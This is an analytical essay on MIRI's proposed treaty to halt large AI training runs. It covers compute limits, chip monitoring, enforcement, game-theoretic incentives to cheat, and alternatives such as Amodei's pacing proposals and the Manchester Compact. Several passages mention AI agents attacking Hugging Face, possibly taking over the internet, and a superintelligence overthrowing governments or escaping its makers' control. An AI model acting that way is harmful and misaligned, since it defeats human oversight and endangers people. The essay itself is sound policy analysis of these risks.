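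The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, with a technical body to supervise AI training. The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows which training run would produce one, the treaty limits the size of every run, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The table shows how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest group that anyone could keep without monitoring, would take to reach each limit.

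| Training operations | What the treaty would require above this limit | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 15 days |
| 10^23 | No further training of models that predate the treaty | 5 months |
| 10^24 | No training | 4 years |

The times come from a simple formula:

time = training operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used)

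An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At half capacity, 16 of them perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second, so they reach 10^22 operations in about 15 days and 10^24 in four years. The figures in the treaty's commentary are 7.3 days and two years because they are based on 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists, but the ban on larger training runs would affect every leading company. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, roughly four and five times the limit of 10^24. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 38 times the limit. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them,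 but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

Governments would have 120 days to find every group of more than 16 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a diplomatic difficulty. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the MIRI team proposes a similar arrangement for chips.

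The technical body could allow exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, even above 10^24. This comes close to what Soares asked for, but officials would still have to decide when a medical model is general enough to be dangerous.

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last decades if necessary. They suggest that before lifting it, governments might want alignment researchers to have been solving problems for years and to agree on which methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under international monitoring.

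### Whether a 10% risk is enough

Scher and colleagues, who do not rely on Soares's forecast, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement. Their reason is that governments already take strict precautions, such as those in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Whether a halt is worthwhile also depends on how much it lowers the risk of extinction and what people lose by it. Suppose it cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. With eight billion people alive, that saves 480 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, and if new general-purpose AI would have prevented a third of those deaths, then during a ten-year halt 200 million people would die whom the AI would have saved. The halt is clearly worth it in this case. If the initial risk is 1% and the halt cuts it by the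 same proportion, it saves only 48 million lives and does more harm than good. On these assumptions, the halt breaks even at an initial risk of about 4%.

The assumptions are rough. They leave out everyone who would be born later, which understates the case for a halt, and the chance that enforcing it would start a war, which overstates the case. But they suggest that Soares and someone who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably support the same policy. Someone who shares the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would need another reason to support a halt, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of AI, both of which Scher and colleagues also hope it would reduce.

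A lower estimate of the risk makes an agreement harder to keep. Suppose a government assigns a value of 100 to surviving as the only country with a superintelligence, 60 to a world in which both sides keep the agreement, and 0 to extinction. If it thinks a superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, cheating has an expected value of 90, so it is tempted to cheat. At 50%, the expected value of cheating is only 50, and the government does better to comply as long as its rival does.

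If the two governments put the risk at only 10%, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by breaking a deal that both would rather see kept. They would therefore need good inspectors. Governments that accepted the book's thesis would have little reason to cheat if they trusted each other to believe it too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also applies the term "prisoner's dilemma" to AI companies.

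### Better algorithms and hidden chips

Limits on computing power become weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year:

operations needed after n years = operations needed today ÷ 3^n

At that rate, an AI that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 after a little over four years, so a developer could train it without asking for permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

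This is why the treaty also restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that without them the limits would have to keep falling until inspectors were monitoring home computers. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

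However, their plan has quickly become dated. If training methods were improving two to three times as fast by late 2026, as Ajeya Cotra estimated, the four years would shrink to about two or less. Scher and colleagues also warned that governments should act before anyone trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research, because after that they would have to control what people used existing models for as well as limit training. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads a good part of the company's research, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to be more intrusive than the one MIRI's team wrote in 2025.

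A government might also hide chips. According to the treaty's commentary, intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, may or may not find those with 1,000, and would have difficulty below 100. A thousand hidden chips could reach the 10^24 limit in just over three weeks. That would break the agreement but would not produce one of today's leading models. The same chips would need nearly two and a half years to match the training run for Llama 3.1 405B. Inspectors could also look for hidden chips by checking sales records and electricity use and by making surprise visits. The treaty therefore offers fairly good protection against a large secret project, but less against a small one that has discovered a much better way to train AI.

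A country could also leave the agreement openly and start training at once on chips it already had. If the coalition destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and because they thought governments would be more likely to accept such an agreement. Buying the supply chain, as Soares wishes to do, would not solve this problem either, because it would cut off only new chips.

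### Abuse of power and lost benefits

The agreement would let either the American or the Chinese government block any training run above 10^22 operations in any member country. Each run would need written approval from both governments' inspectors, who would have access to all of its code and data. Countries outside the coalition could not own AI chips that might lead to a superintelligence. A government could also use the system to watch its own researchers or hold back companies it disliked.

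Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think carrying on as before is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer to someone who thinks alignment will be easy, but it is less relevant to anyone who accepts the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a superintelligence built with current methods to obey its makers, so they see the choice as one between a risk of government abuse and near-certain extinction.

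People would also lose some of AI's benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Medical exceptions would preserve some of this progress, but less if the best medical AI is a general-purpose model rather than a specialised system. Amodei expects it to be a general-purpose model.

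### The use of force

The nuclear comparison shows that rivals can agree to inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, countries agreed to scrap dozens of their largest warships. MIRI's team cites these cases as evidence that such agreements are possible, not that a halt to AI development would work. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all obtained nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived those failures, but if the book is right, it would not survive a single violation that produced a superintelligence.

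Scher and colleagues would begin enforcement with diplomacy, export controls and economic sanctions. If those failed, countries could escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. The commentary suggests that governments could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage, but retaliation could do far more damage. Unlike Canada, China has nuclear weapons, and bombing a Chinese data centre could start the kind of war that arms control exists to prevent. The coalition could use Soares's most extreme measure fairly safely only against countries that cannot retaliate strongly, which excludes the countries closest to superintelligence.

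Using force would also require better evidence than anyone now has. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. Nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, so a government might attack a harmless data centre or leave a deadly one alone. Soares's condition that the project must have "a real chance" of succeeding is sensible, but no one can yet test whether a project meets it. With a clear limit such as 10^24 operations, every country would at least know in advance what it must not do, even if crossing the limit once was very unlikely to be fatal.

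### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement did not exist when they wrote it, because neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough.

More people in the AI industry have since come to support some kind of slowdown. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) finds merit in the criticism that followed, including the complaint that the companies were asking the government to stop work they could stop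 themselves. OpenAI did pause its own model training for a time after the Hugging Face attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

None of this is support for Soares's halt, and some people who eventually want a slowdown think it is too early for one. One objection in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil was that people still would not understand the stakes if development paused now. Patel reports that both guests agreed the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

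Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to halt development, because nobody can tell how close AI is to being dangerous, and a plan to stop just in time could easily stop too late. Chips also spread to more places each year. Waiting might build support, since a government that has seen an AI do serious harm will be more willing to accept the sacrifices that prevention requires. To avoid depending on a sudden change of mind, Scher and colleagues propose starting with openness and confidence-building measures and moving to stricter limits as political will grows.

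### Slowing down instead of stopping

Amodei has proposed the most detailed alternative to a halt from inside the industry. In his September essay he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. But he says pacing progress does not mean halting training.

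Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument supports a longer halt than he wants, because if researchers can learn so much from the models of 2026, they would have plenty to study for several years without training more powerful ones.

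*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The point about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against MIRI's agreement, which would also bind China, unless China could cheat undetected.

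He also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies. Another rule would make companies wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January 2027, mainly to improve security and alignment. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers to alignment and safety work, which could matter more than the delay.

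The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

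A five-month delay is about 4% of the decade in Soares's forecast, so it would barely change the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036. Pacing would have to help mainly by making superintelligence less likely to kill everyone. Amodei thinks this is achievable and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

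Lifland would need many years of slowdown to believe the risk was very small. The United States cannot gain that much time alone. Amodei says its lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain about six months. Lifland therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an agreement, perhaps the one MIRI's team wrote. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without falling behind. This plan shares Soares's immediate aim, but it also gives governments an option short of war if diplomacy fails.

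Paul Christiano proposes a more limited pause. He thinks that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. According to Patel, Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Soares would want the halt to continue even after companies had that security, until people knew how to align a superintelligence.

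### A prohibition or a promise of control

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the public statement closest to Soares's position. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to carry out this prohibition. The statement sets no limit on training, which makes it easier to sign. Someone could support it while believing that companies should keep training general-purpose AI for years, so its signatures do not measure support for the halt Soares described to Thompson.

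The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 on a "Manchester Compact" whose central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says such an agreement is urgently needed. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

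As proposed, the compact would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model, and governments can keep a promise to stay in control only if they have methods that work. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, current safety methods have "significant limitations" and no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. If the institute is right, governments could sign the compact in good faith and be unable to keep it.

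The compact could still make a stricter agreement easier to reach. The G20 includes the United States and China, which have already taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Regular reports and independent checks would give each government practice in verifying what the other says about its AI. MIRI's staged plan starts with measures of this kind.
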